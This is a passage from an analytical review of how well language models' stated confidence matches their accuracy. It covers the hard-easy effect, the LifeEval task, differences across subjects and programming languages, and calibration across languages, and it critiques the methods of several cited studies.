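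The remedy is to use half the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues did this with 17 sets of results from their own laboratory, all with randomly drawn questions, and also corrected for the ends of the confidence scale. Before these corrections, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. Either correction alone reduced this to about 4 points, and both together reduced it to 2 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. They warned that errors in the two corrections might accumulate.

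Harvey (1997) had already objected to the noise explanation because its supporters were using "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. He also thought that some overconfidence remained when researchers chose their questions properly. That is compatible with the later review, which found a small amount of overconfidence on hard random questions before making the corrections.

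Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, goes further and argues that the effect reveals almost nothing about whoever shows it. Take several question sets, with accuracy $a$ and mean confidence $c$ on each. The covariance between accuracy and overconfidence is

$$\text{cov}(a,\,c-a)=\text{sd}(a)\,\bigl[\,r\,\text{sd}(c)-\text{sd}(a)\,\bigr]$$

where $r$ is the correlation between accuracy and confidence. A negative value is a hard-easy effect, and it appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy from set to set. Someone who fills in confidence figures without reading the questions has an $r$ of zero and always shows the effect. So does someone who is perfectly calibrated on every question, because luck moves their accuracy and leaves their confidence alone.

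The argument is correct, but it matters less when question sets are large. With 1,000 questions per set and 75% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 points, and a calibrated model would show hardly any effect across sets that really differ in difficulty. If a large effect remains, the model's confidence varies too little with difficulty.

That need not be irrational. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, describe a student who has taken a quiz but not seen the result. The student has a prior expectation $m$ and an impression $s$ of how it went, and a sensible estimate lies between them:

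$$\text{estimate}=w\,m+(1-w)\,s$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the impression becomes less reliable. Suppose the student expected 5 out of 10 and $w$ is 0.25. An impression of 9 after an easy quiz gives an estimate of 8, and an impression of 1 after a hard quiz gives an estimate of 2. When the impressions are accurate on average, such students underestimate their scores on easy quizzes and overestimate them on hard ones, even though they make the best use of what they know.

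A language model with only a rough indication of its accuracy on each topic might also keep its confidence near its average accuracy across topics. It would then be underconfident on familiar topics and overconfident on those with little training data. This could hide a real effect of familiarity. If familiarity raised overconfidence by 10 points and easier questions lowered it by 15, the familiar topic would look underconfident by 5 points.

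### Eleven models on easy and hard tests

Michael and colleagues tested five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models, all from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' overall overconfidence of 9 points depends on the mix of questions, since they were overconfident on the hard sets and underconfident on the easy ones. Averaging the published results for the eleven models gives the following figures for the four sets in which they chose from fixed answers:

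| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| Reading passages (SAT) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| School science (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |

In the fifth set, the models judged answers that the researchers supplied. On average, they were 69% confident that an answer was correct, while 52% of the answers were correct. Average confidence was 96% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54% for o3.

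The logic puzzles are the most useful of these tests because every model was given the same ones. Four models got at least 95% of them right and were underconfident by 2 points on average. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right and were overconfident by 41 points on average. So a test's difficulty depends on the model, and the amount of text on a subject is not enough to predict it. Every model gave a usable answer to only 86 of the puzzles, but a difference this large is unlikely to be luck.

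Accuracy doesn't fully explain how underconfident the models were. They did about equally well on the reading passages and the science questions, yet they were more than twice as underconfident on the passages. The two sets differ in subject and format, and Michael and colleagues note that the answers to the science questions may have appeared in the models' training data. Any of these could account for the difference.

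### LifeEval

Whole tests differ in more than difficulty, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Michael and colleagues therefore wrote LifeEval, the age-at-death task from the first section, in which only difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex, a minimum age and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A question about an 80-year-old with a 20-year margin is easy, while one about a 25-year-old with a one-year margin is very hard.

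Nobody has to wait for anyone to die, because official American life tables give the probability of dying at each age. If a model guesses age $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, for someone of sex $s$ who has reached age $b$, its chance of success is

$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(b,s)\,q_i(s)$$

Here $S_i$ is the probability of living to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Difficulty is 1 minus the highest $p$ that any guess could have.

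This design takes success rates from a table, so lucky and unlucky answers cannot create a slope, which was one of the problems that Juslin and colleagues identified. The hard-easy effect was still large. The models were overconfident by about 25 points with a one-year margin and underconfident by about 12 with a 20-year margin. Between these margins, confidence rose only 56% as much as the probability of success. The ends of the scale may still contribute to the effect, since the true probability with a one-year margin was only about 10%, which leaves more room for confidence to be too high than too low.

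The average also hides a sharp contrast between reasoning and chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Added overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The chat models and the reasoning models guessed ages almost equally well, but they differed in their confidence. Even the best possible guesses would have succeeded only 56.8% of the time. Claude Haiku 3 was the most extreme, with overconfidence that rose by 10 points for every 10 points of difficulty, which means its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence rose by half a point. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an increase of 1.9 points, close to those of the reasoning models, although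 Michael and colleagues class it as a chat model.

Some of this contrast might come from models remembering the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read all the responses for signs that the model knew specific table values. It found strong evidence in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and in none of GPT-4o's. Among responses with no such evidence, the average increases barely changed, at 2.0 points for the reasoning models and 7.3 for the chat models. Three of the reasoning models had 45 or fewer responses left, so those averages are shaky. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because 692 of its 751 responses remained. Its overconfidence rose by only 1.8 points per 10 points of difficulty, so good calibration on this task does not seem to require remembering the tables.

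LifeEval shows that difficulty alone can change overconfidence by 36 points within one subject. A gap of that size between familiar and obscure topics would therefore not prove that coverage matters. Models are more overconfident in rare programming languages, but those languages are also harder for them, so difficulty could explain that gap too.

But LifeEval cannot show the effect of coverage, because all its questions are on the same subject. More training data also would not let a model predict a stranger's death to within a year, and the question states that narrow margin, which signals that it is hard. When a model lacks a fact because few people wrote about it, the question may give no sign of the gap. Confidence might then fall even less than it did in LifeEval, or it might fall further if an unfamiliar name acts as a warning.

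To compare familiar and sparse questions of equal difficulty, researchers have to choose a measure of difficulty. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, compared several measures using 29 models and three datasets. These included how much human annotators disagreed about the right label (for example, whether one sentence contradicts another), how many models got the item wrong, and how early in training they learned it. The human and model measures were positively correlated, but often weakly, and their relationship was neither linear nor consistently increasing. Two topics that match on human disagreement can therefore differ in how often models fail on them. Matching on the tested model's own accuracy avoids that mismatch, but the familiar questions that qualify will be unusually hard for their topic and the sparse ones unusually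 easy.

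## Which subject areas show the largest gap between confidence and accuracy?

Models tend to be most overconfident in the subjects where they get the fewest answers right, such as rare programming languages. These subjects often have little training text, so the published comparisons mostly count against the idea that calibration is worse on familiar topics. But almost none of the comparisons separate training coverage from difficulty, and several measure discrimination (how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones) instead of calibration.

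### Python and COBOL

Programming languages are a good test case because people have published far more code in some than in others, yet researchers can ask much the same questions about each. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* tested six models, from the small Mistral 7B to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, on multiple-choice questions about 37 languages. Most languages had about 1,000 questions, but Ceylon had only 90. One question is which data types in Perl have a dollar sign before the variable name.

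The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model stated a number between 0 and 1 with each answer. For relative confidence, it saw two questions and said which one it was more confident of answering. The researchers then treated each question as a chess player who wins whenever the model prefers it, and rated the questions with the Elo system from chess. If two questions have ratings $S_i$ and $S_j$, the expected chance that the first one wins is

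$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(S_j-S_i)/400}}$$

An unexpected win raises a question's rating more than an expected one. At the end, the researchers rescaled the ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. They repeated the process with a similar system called TrueSkill.

The paper's main finding is that models were more overconfident in programming languages they handled badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, the models tended to be better calibrated or underconfident. The paper shows these gaps only in charts, so it gives no figure for GPT-4o's overconfidence in COBOL.

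Relative confidence can't support this finding, because a rescaled rating is not a probability. If a model became 20 points more confident about every question, its choices between questions would stay the same, and so would its ratings. The researchers also suggest that the best models may be underconfident, because their accuracy exceeds their relative confidence. But a well-calibrated model with high accuracy could easily show the same gap, since its ratings have to spread from 0 to 1 regardless of its accuracy.

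A more serious problem is that the tables correlate accuracy with absolute minus relative confidence, not with confidence minus accuracy as one would expect. The rank correlation across languages is 0.775, and the researchers conclude that overestimation, defined this way, is higher where models perform better, which taken literally is the opposite of their main finding.

It isn't good evidence for the opposite either. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in Python and 75% in COBOL, with average relative confidence ratings of 0.60 and 0.50. The tables' measure, absolute minus relative confidence, is 35 points for Python and 25 for COBOL, which makes the model look more overconfident in Python. But if it gets 95% right in Python and 30% in COBOL, it is perfectly calibrated in Python and overconfident by 45 points in COBOL.

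Some of the figures also appear to be copying errors. The correlations across languages and across models are identical to three decimal places, and so are their p-values. A correlation of 0.775 across six models would have a p-value of about 0.07. The reported p-value, about 2 in 100 million, fits the 37 languages instead, so the row for models is probably a duplicate of the row for languages. The same three coefficients also appear as the baseline for an experiment that used only eight languages.

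The comparison with popularity rankings doesn't help either. The rank correlations range from 0.68 to 0.80, but the table labels them as correlations with perceived performance, which is confidence, not overconfidence. Their p-values are consistent with a sample of roughly 13 to 20 languages, so many of the rarest may be missing.

The most promising experiment changed the training data directly. The researchers trained some models on one of eight programming languages and others on all eight, and reported that the effect grew stronger with specialisation. The rank correlation was 0.775 before this training, 0.831 after training on all eight languages and 0.921 after training on one. However, these figures again use absolute minus relative confidence, so they don't show whether overconfidence rose or fell. To find out, we would need the stated confidence and accuracy in the trained language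 before and after training. For example, if training on Prolog raised confidence from 80% to 90% and accuracy from 40% to 60%, overconfidence would fall from 40 percentage points to 30. If accuracy rose only to 45%, overconfidence would rise to 45 points.

The remaining evidence is the pattern in the charts of stated confidence and accuracy, which is less apparent for Mistral and Phi-3 , models that were overconfident in general. The charts sort languages by accuracy, so the pattern may only reflect the hard-easy effect. Wrong answer keys could also contribute. The appendix breaks off before it explains how the researchers produced the questions at scale, and if the keys for rare languages contain more mistakes, correct answers in those languages would count as overconfident errors. A programmer has some reason to discount a model's stated confidence more in COBOL than in Python, but the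 paper does not show that the amount of training text causes the difference.

### People, places and dates

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on three sets of factual questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. GPT-4o got 90% right on TriviaQA, the easiest set, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07. It got 56% right on FaVIQ, with an ECE of 0.32, and 35% right on the deliberately hard SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.45. The other eight models followed the same order.

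Most SimpleQA questions ask for a date, a number, a person or a place. Chhikara ran them in two formats. In one, the model had to produce the answer itself, and in the other it chose from the correct answer and three wrong ones. Averaging the published results over the nine models gives these figures:

| Answer type | Accuracy without options | ECE without options | Accuracy with options | ECE with options |
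|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12% | 0.72 | 51% | 0.26 |
| Number | 11% | 0.72 | 47% | 0.30 |
| Person | 9% | 0.71 | 59% | 0.22 |
| Place | 17% | 0.63 | 48% | 0.32 |

Places had the lowest ECE without options but the highest with options, where people had the lowest. Accuracy explains this reversal better than training coverage does, because in each format the type with the highest accuracy also had the lowest ECE. Chhikara takes the models' relatively strong performance on places as a sign that training data covers geography well. That may be true, but coverage alone cannot explain the reversal, because the questions and the training data were the same in both formats.

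The models seem to have been about equally confident on all four types when they had no answer options. ECE was so high that most answers must have been overconfident, so adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of mean confidence, which is between 80% and 83% for each type. The models were better calibrated on places than on people mainly because they got more of the questions about places right.

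The four-option results depend partly on the wrong options, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. Its incorrect names of people may have been easier to rule out than its incorrect place names. That would explain the change in difficulty, and it would also confirm how easily a test's format can change which subject looks worst.

### From general knowledge to medicine and law

Broader comparisons across academic subjects usually use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics and law. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, measured confidence from the probabilities that models gave to the answer letters. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.13 over the 57 subjects and was 0.20 on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance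 exams. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, ECE was 0.20 on MMLU and 0.27 on MedMCQA.

Small samples tend to inflate ECE, and many MMLU subjects have little more than 100 questions, so the true difference may be larger. However, the tables don't give accuracy alongside these figures, and the medical questions may simply be harder. Medicine is also a poor example of a subject with little training text because, although specialised, it has a vast published literature, and MMLU itself includes several medical subjects.

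An average over 57 subjects can't show which were worst, but it is better than pooling all the questions. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) averages across domains because easy domains can otherwise hide poor calibration in hard ones. Suppose a test has 900 questions in an easy subject, where a model is overconfident by 2 points, and 100 in a hard subject, where it is overconfident by 40. Its average overconfidence is about 6 points if all the questions are pooled, but 21 points if the two subjects count equally.

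*I-CALM* (2026) reports GPT-4o mini's calibration by subject on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model was about equally well calibrated in most subjects, but its ECE was notably higher in law and engineering. This held for both stated confidence and token probability, and rewording the prompt made little difference. The model also gave more false answers in those two subjects, so difficulty is again an obvious explanation. Poor coverage is a less obvious one, at least for law, because courts and legislatures publish enormous amounts of text.

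Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tried to arrange question sets from general to specialised. They started with TruthfulQA, which covers everyday topics such as health and law, then used MMLU and MedMCQA. Five models wrote their own answers, and one of the five, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether all the answers were correct. Kapikiran and colleagues compared nine measures of confidence. For the simplest, they asked the model whether its answer was right and read the probability it gave to "yes". Averaged over the five models, this measure gives the following results:

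| Question set | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (general) | 54% | 0.65 |
| MMLU (academic) | 47% | 0.63 |
| MedMCQA (medical) | 31% | 0.63 |

Accuracy fell by 23 points while discrimination hardly changed. The smallest model, Ministral-3-3B, discriminated better on the two more specialised sets. Its AUROC was 0.57 on TruthfulQA, where it answered 36% of questions correctly, and 0.65 on MedMCQA, where it answered 20% correctly.

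Kapikiran and colleagues describe this as stable calibration, but AUROC measures only discrimination. They also assumed, rather than measured, that medicine has less coverage. TruthfulQA, the general end of their scale, is unusual too, because its questions invite common misconceptions. If popular errors in the training text make models confidently wrong, discrimination would be lower on TruthfulQA than on ordinary familiar topics, which could hide a decline towards the specialised end.

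### Which subjects have the most informative confidence?

Glenberg and Epstein's account of human readers predicts that confidence will be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones in familiar fields, because people base their confidence on the field instead of the question. The largest comparison across subjects for language models is Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026). Cacioli asked 33 models up to 1,500 MMLU questions each, divided 56 of the subjects into six groups, and used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in each group. Confidence was most informative in applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting (mean AUROC 0.75), and least informative in natural science (0.66) and formal reasoning, which includes mathematics (0.65).

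High accuracy does not explain this order. Of the six groups, the models were least accurate in the professional subjects (83%) and most accurate in the humanities (92%), where AUROC was 0.69. Cacioli suggests that professional questions depend on specific facts, which a model either retrieves or doesn't, while on a formal problem it can follow plausible steps to a wrong answer. This hypothesis is about the kind of thinking each subject requires. Cacioli did not measure training data coverage, and it isn't clear whether the data includes more text about accounting or about physics.

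The result for law is compatible with *I-CALM*, which found that law was one of the two worst-calibrated subjects. A model's confidence can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones well and still be too high.

The order of subjects averaged over 33 models is much more reliable than the results for any one model. When Cacioli randomly split the questions in half, a single model's order of subjects in one half barely predicted its order in the other, with a typical correlation of 0.16. Half of the combinations of model and subject group had 20 or fewer wrong answers, which is very few for estimating AUROC. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.89 in professional subjects and 0.49 in natural science, but its run covered only 981 questions.

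Errors in extracting confidence values from the answers can also create a dramatic result. The first version of Cacioli's paper reported that the confidence of the open model GPT-oss-120B barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. But the software had entered a confidence of 50 for 980 answers where it found no number. On the 518 answers where the model did state its confidence, the AUROC was 0.80.

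The answer format may account for some of the weakness in formal reasoning. Cacioli's prompt asked for a letter and a number but no working. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence before and after a model solves a problem. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.50 beforehand, no better than chance, and 0.79 afterwards. The gains for factual recall were modest. Glenberg and Epstein found a similar improvement when their readers rated confidence after answering. A ranking of subjects may therefore depend on whether the model works through the problem before giving its confidence.

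Cacioli also compared successive models on the same questions. Accuracy rose from 79% for Gemma 3 27B to 94% for Gemma 4 31B, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77. Yet on the 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong, its mean confidence was 91%. Like Han and Dunning's experts, it made fewer mistakes but was still very confident in them. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as Opus 4.1, at about 95%, but its mean confidence was only 72% on the 31 questions that it alone got wrong. So a more accurate model is not necessarily more confident in its mistakes.

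*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) comes closer to comparing familiar topics with less familiar ones, using questions from TriviaQA. It measures how informative a model's confidence is about whether its answer is correct. For all four models, confidence was least informative in science and technology. It was most informative in pop culture and entertainment for three of them and in sports for the fourth. If web text covers celebrities and football more thoroughly than science, this counts against the prediction that models discriminate poorly between their right and wrong answers in familiar fields. But that difference in coverage is a guess, and trivia questions about science may also require different knowledge from those about singers.

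Large differences between subjects can remain even after models are trained on the task. Gong and colleagues trained three models to predict journal tiers. In psychology, the models were on average 24 points more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, compared with only 7 points in management. Publication may be more predictable in one field than in the other, regardless of what the models have read about them.

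### Obscure details of well-known subjects

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions, 50 of each of four types. One type combines a familiar subject with a detail that hardly anyone remembers, such as the fifth word of the seventh chapter of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. The other three are spatial puzzles, precise calculations, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

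Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about words in famous books and about spatial puzzles. Across all four question types, it got 55% right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% right, with an ECE of 0.07, and was underconfident on every type. These results go against a simple version of Fisher and Keil's account, in which having read a lot about a subject leads to overconfidence about its forgotten details, since Opus was underconfident about famous books and Flash-Lite was also overconfident about spatial puzzles.

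The OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models often refused to reproduce words from copyrighted books, which makes their results harder to interpret. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time on average, so these answers are perfectly calibrated, and refusals can make a model look better calibrated than it is.

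The unknowable questions are the extreme case of missing coverage, and the better models were underconfident on them. They generally gave 25% confidence, as if guessing, but were right considerably more often than that. The rival prediction implies the opposite, that models will be overconfident on subjects with little training text. But a question about a kiosk on one particular day makes it fairly obvious that the model can't know the answer, while a question about a little-known film director does not.

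AA-Omniscience includes many more obscure details, across a wider range of subjects. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. One asks in which version of NumPy, a very widely used Python library, a minor feature first appeared. Models did not state a confidence. Instead, the prompt told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, and Jackson and colleagues scored them with

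$$\text{index}=100\times\frac{\text{correct}-\text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

An answer raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, so a calibrated model that answered only when its confidence was above 50% would score at least zero on average. Three of the 36 models scored above zero, which suggests that most answered too readily, although the prompt did not tell them the exact penalty. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort got 39% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the highest score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers.

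Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. These rankings are useful for choosing a model, but they don't identify the domain with the worst calibration, because Jackson and colleagues compared models within each domain, on a scale from that domain's lowest score to its highest. A model near the top in law and near the bottom in health might still be more reliable in health. The index also combines how much a model knows with how readily it admits ignorance, so a low score can mean either that the model knows little or that it guesses a lot.

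The question filter is another obstacle. Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from several laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. This probably removed more of the ordinary questions in subjects the models knew well and left the obscure ones. A software question in AA-Omniscience may therefore be as hard as a legal one, even if the training data contains far more about software. The filter also makes the questions less representative of what people normally ask.

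Only the programming-language study ranks its subjects by an outside indicator of how well training data covers them. The others at most assume that one subject has more training text than another.

| Study | Coverage contrast | Direction found | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* | Popularity rankings of programming languages | More overconfidence in rare languages | Rare languages are harder for the models |
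| Chhikara | Places assumed to be well covered | Places had the lowest ECE without options and the highest with them | Options change the difficulty |
| Luo and colleagues | None measured; 57 subjects against medicine | Higher ECE in medicine | Difficulty of the medical questions |
| *I-CALM* | None measured | Highest ECE in law and engineering | More false answers in both |
| Kapikiran and colleagues | Medicine assumed to be poorly covered | Discrimination about the same | The general questions invite misconceptions |
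| Cacioli | None measured | Best discrimination in professional subjects | Prompt did not ask for working |
| *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* | None measured | Confidence most informative in pop culture or sports, least in science | Kind of knowledge required |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | None measured | Differs between models | Each type is a different task |
| Jackson and colleagues | None measured | Leading model differs by domain | Scores scaled separately in each domain |

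## Does overconfidence change when the same question is asked in a language with less training data?

Most comparisons between subjects are unreliable because subjects differ in the kind of thinking they require as well as in how much text they have. Asking the same question in different languages avoids much of this problem. For example, a question about the capital of France has the same answer in English and in Yoruba, a West African language with far less text online. If overconfidence is worse where training data is plentiful, models should be most overconfident in languages with a lot of text, which researchers call high-resource. The rival prediction is that they are most overconfident in low-resource languages like Yoruba.

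Translating a question changes more than the amount of training data available in its language. A bad translation can make the question ambiguous or its answer key wrong. A model may also misunderstand a Yoruba question about a fact it could give in English, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. Words in many low-resource languages break into more tokens, which lowers the probability of the whole answer even if the model is no less likely to be right. And a language with less text overall may have more text about some topics, such as a local festival.

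### Counting facts in twelve languages

Researchers can check how much text a fact has in each language if the training data is public. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for OLMo-7B, an open model trained mostly on English, in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They took 1,197 facts, such as capitals, birthplaces and religions, in 12 languages. For each fact in each language, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. They checked whether the model's full reply contained the answer, because different answers can start with the same token, as "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" do with "Ant".

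The logarithm of the number of documents in which a fact appeared correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer across all languages. Part of this correlation probably reflects the difference between English and the other languages, but the model was also more accurate on more frequent facts within each language. In Russian, it was almost always right about facts that appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

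Frequency is less useful for predicting individual answers. For each language, Liu and colleagues tried a rule that predicts a correct answer whenever a fact's frequency passes a threshold. In Arabic, the rule was right 83% of the time. But the model got only 210 of the 1,197 Arabic facts right, so always predicting a wrong answer would have been right 82% of the time.

Of those 210 correct answers, 209 were about facts below the threshold, although the threshold was high, at 3,485 documents. Liu and colleagues attribute many such successes to English text, particularly when the answer is a name. As evidence, they report that the model's internal representations of questions about rare facts were closer to those of the English versions when it answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. So although there is less training text in Arabic than in English, the model can still draw on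 what it learned in English when asked a question in Arabic, and the difference in coverage is smaller than the sizes of the two languages suggest.

The counts are flawed because "France" and "Paris" look the same in French and English, so a match could come from text in either language. Removing such facts hardly changed the results. The study shows that translation changes coverage, but it doesn't show what happens to calibration because it measured only accuracy, not confidence.

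### The first calibration studies

In 2022, Ahuja and colleagues tested the calibration of an earlier generation of multilingual models. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reports that they found worse calibration in low-resource languages and in languages structurally distant from English. These two properties often go together, so it is hard to tell whether the amount of text or the distance from English is responsible. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) also reported poor calibration outside English. Adding a few translated examples to the training or calibration data improved calibration considerably, so some of the error was probably not due to missing knowledge.

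In *MlingConf*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested chat models in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. They had GPT-4 translate questions on trivia, science, common sense and mathematics, then dropped any question whose meaning differed across the five languages. This removed 762 of the 2,000 trivia questions but only one of the 1,319 mathematics problems. Trivia is evidently much harder to translate, and without this check researchers could mistake bad translations for bad calibration.

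GPT-3.5's calibration error (ECE), averaged over the four subjects and three measures of confidence, was 0.23 in English, about 0.30 in French, Chinese and Japanese, and 0.41 in Thai, the language with the least text. Its discrimination hardly changed, with an AUROC of 0.69 in English and 0.68 in Thai. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.23 in both English and French, and 0.35 in Thai.

### Questions about one country

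There is less text in Thai than in English overall, but there may well be more in Thai about Thai schools or local history. Xue and colleagues tested this with 857 questions about the society, culture and geography of Britain, the United States, France, China, Japan and Thailand, asking each one in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Models were generally most accurate, and their confidence most reliable, in the language of the place in question.

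If the local language has more text on these questions, this result counts against the original claim, because calibration was better where coverage was better. But Xue and colleagues assumed this difference in coverage without counting documents. A Thai name or custom may also become ambiguous in English, which would make the English question harder regardless of the model's training data.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yin and colleagues, which found that English was often the best language for asking models about a country, even when people there speak another language. English text about China is plentiful, and the models of the time were weak in other languages. The local language is therefore not necessarily the better-covered one for a local question. A count like the one Liu and colleagues made could show which language covers each fact better.

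### Does confidence fall along with accuracy?

To tell overconfidence from underconfidence, we need accuracy and confidence separately. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, provide both for Llama 3.1 8B. They used human translations of MMLU's four-option questions into 14 languages, with 1,000 questions per language, and took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Averaging their results by group gives these figures:

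| Language group | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | −2.4 points |
| German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean | 48.7% | 40.3% | −8.5 points |
| Indonesian, Hindi, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili, Yoruba | 36.3% | 32.3% | −4.0 points |

Accuracy fell by 25 points and confidence by 27 from English to the low-resource group. The model was slightly underconfident in both, so neither prediction fits these results well. Yoruba was the only language in the table on which the model was overconfident, by 2 points.

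The table leaves out Chinese and Japanese, where mean confidence was 23.2% and 24.0%. The most probable of four options must have a probability of at least 25%, so something went wrong in those measurements. The model may have given some of its probability to tokens other than the four option letters. If that also happened in other languages, the table understates the model's confidence in them, and it may not have been underconfident.

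Zhou and colleagues emphasise a much larger gap, with an ECE of 0.05 in English and an average of 0.23 elsewhere. But some of their ECE values are impossible under the usual definition. With $a$ for accuracy, and $c_r$ and $c_w$ for mean confidence in right and wrong answers,

$$\text{ECE}\le(1-a)\,c_w+a\,(1-c_r)$$

because ECE cannot exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome. For Chinese, the published figures give a limit of 0.36, but the reported ECE is 0.42. Zhou and colleagues may have given every bin the same weight, which would let a few unusual answers inflate the result.

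They also report that calibration improves with the amount of text in a language. They used Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants, and estimated coverage from each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The rank correlation between this share and Llama's Brier score was −0.59. However, the Brier score also depends on accuracy, so this correlation by itself is weak evidence about calibration. In Lao, Llama got 32.5% of the answers right and had a Brier score of 0.215. A perfectly calibrated model that gave every Lao answer 32.5% confidence would score 0.219. Llama's ECE was only 0.02 in Lao, compared with 0.13 in German, where it got 87% right.

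The evidence on discrimination is stronger. Llama was 24 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones in English, but the gap averaged only 6 points in other languages. AUROC was 6 to 16 points higher in English for all eight model families tested. This contradicts the idea, drawn from Glenberg and Epstein's work on readers, that confidence is least informative where a model has read the most. Xue and colleagues found almost no difference in AUROC between languages, but they tested fewer languages and mostly used questions without answer options.

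### Models that stay confident outside English

Aya, a multilingual model from the company Cohere, behaved differently. Its mean confidence across all 15 languages was 77%, but fewer than half of its answers were correct. Its confidence was distributed similarly in English and the other languages, while its accuracy was 57% in English and averaged 45% in the others. Aya was therefore overconfident everywhere, and probably more so outside English, as the rival prediction implies.

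Llama also looked much more overconfident in other languages when it wrote its own answers. On mathematics word problems, it got 64% right in English and 18% in Bengali. With confidence measured as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, ECE was 0.15 in English and 0.69 in Bengali. If those values are roughly right, mean confidence was about 80% in English and at least as high in Bengali, even though accuracy was 46 points lower. But this measure averages over the whole worked solution, most of which may be easy to predict even when the final number is wrong.

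Factual questions are more relevant to coverage. On open-ended factual questions, the same measure gave an ECE of 0.14 in English and an average of 0.34 in six other languages (German, Spanish, French, Russian, Japanese and Thai). Verbalized confidence gave 0.27 and 0.41. Most of the six languages have plenty of text, so the result is more informative about English than about languages with very little data.

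A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and some of the loss of calibration outside English seems to occur in the last few. Zhou and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer at each layer. Calibration kept improving up to the last layer in English, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier. Combining the better-calibrated layers for each language, without changing any answers, raised Llama's AUROC on the translated MMLU questions from 0.64 to 0.73. So the layers contained some information about which answers were right that the final probabilities did not reflect. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training centred on English adapts the last layers to English at the expense of other languages.

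### Training in one language and testing in another

A base model, trained only to predict text, is usually then instruction-tuned on examples of requests and good replies, most of them in high-resource languages. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three small base models on three sets of such examples, then tested them on translated versions of MMLU. They conclude that tuning raises confidence in low-resource languages with little or no gain in accuracy.

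That is correct, but their detailed results show that results in English also got worse. The figures below are averages over the three base models and the nine tuned versions. The last column adds ECE to accuracy, which roughly estimates mean confidence because the tuned models were mostly overconfident.

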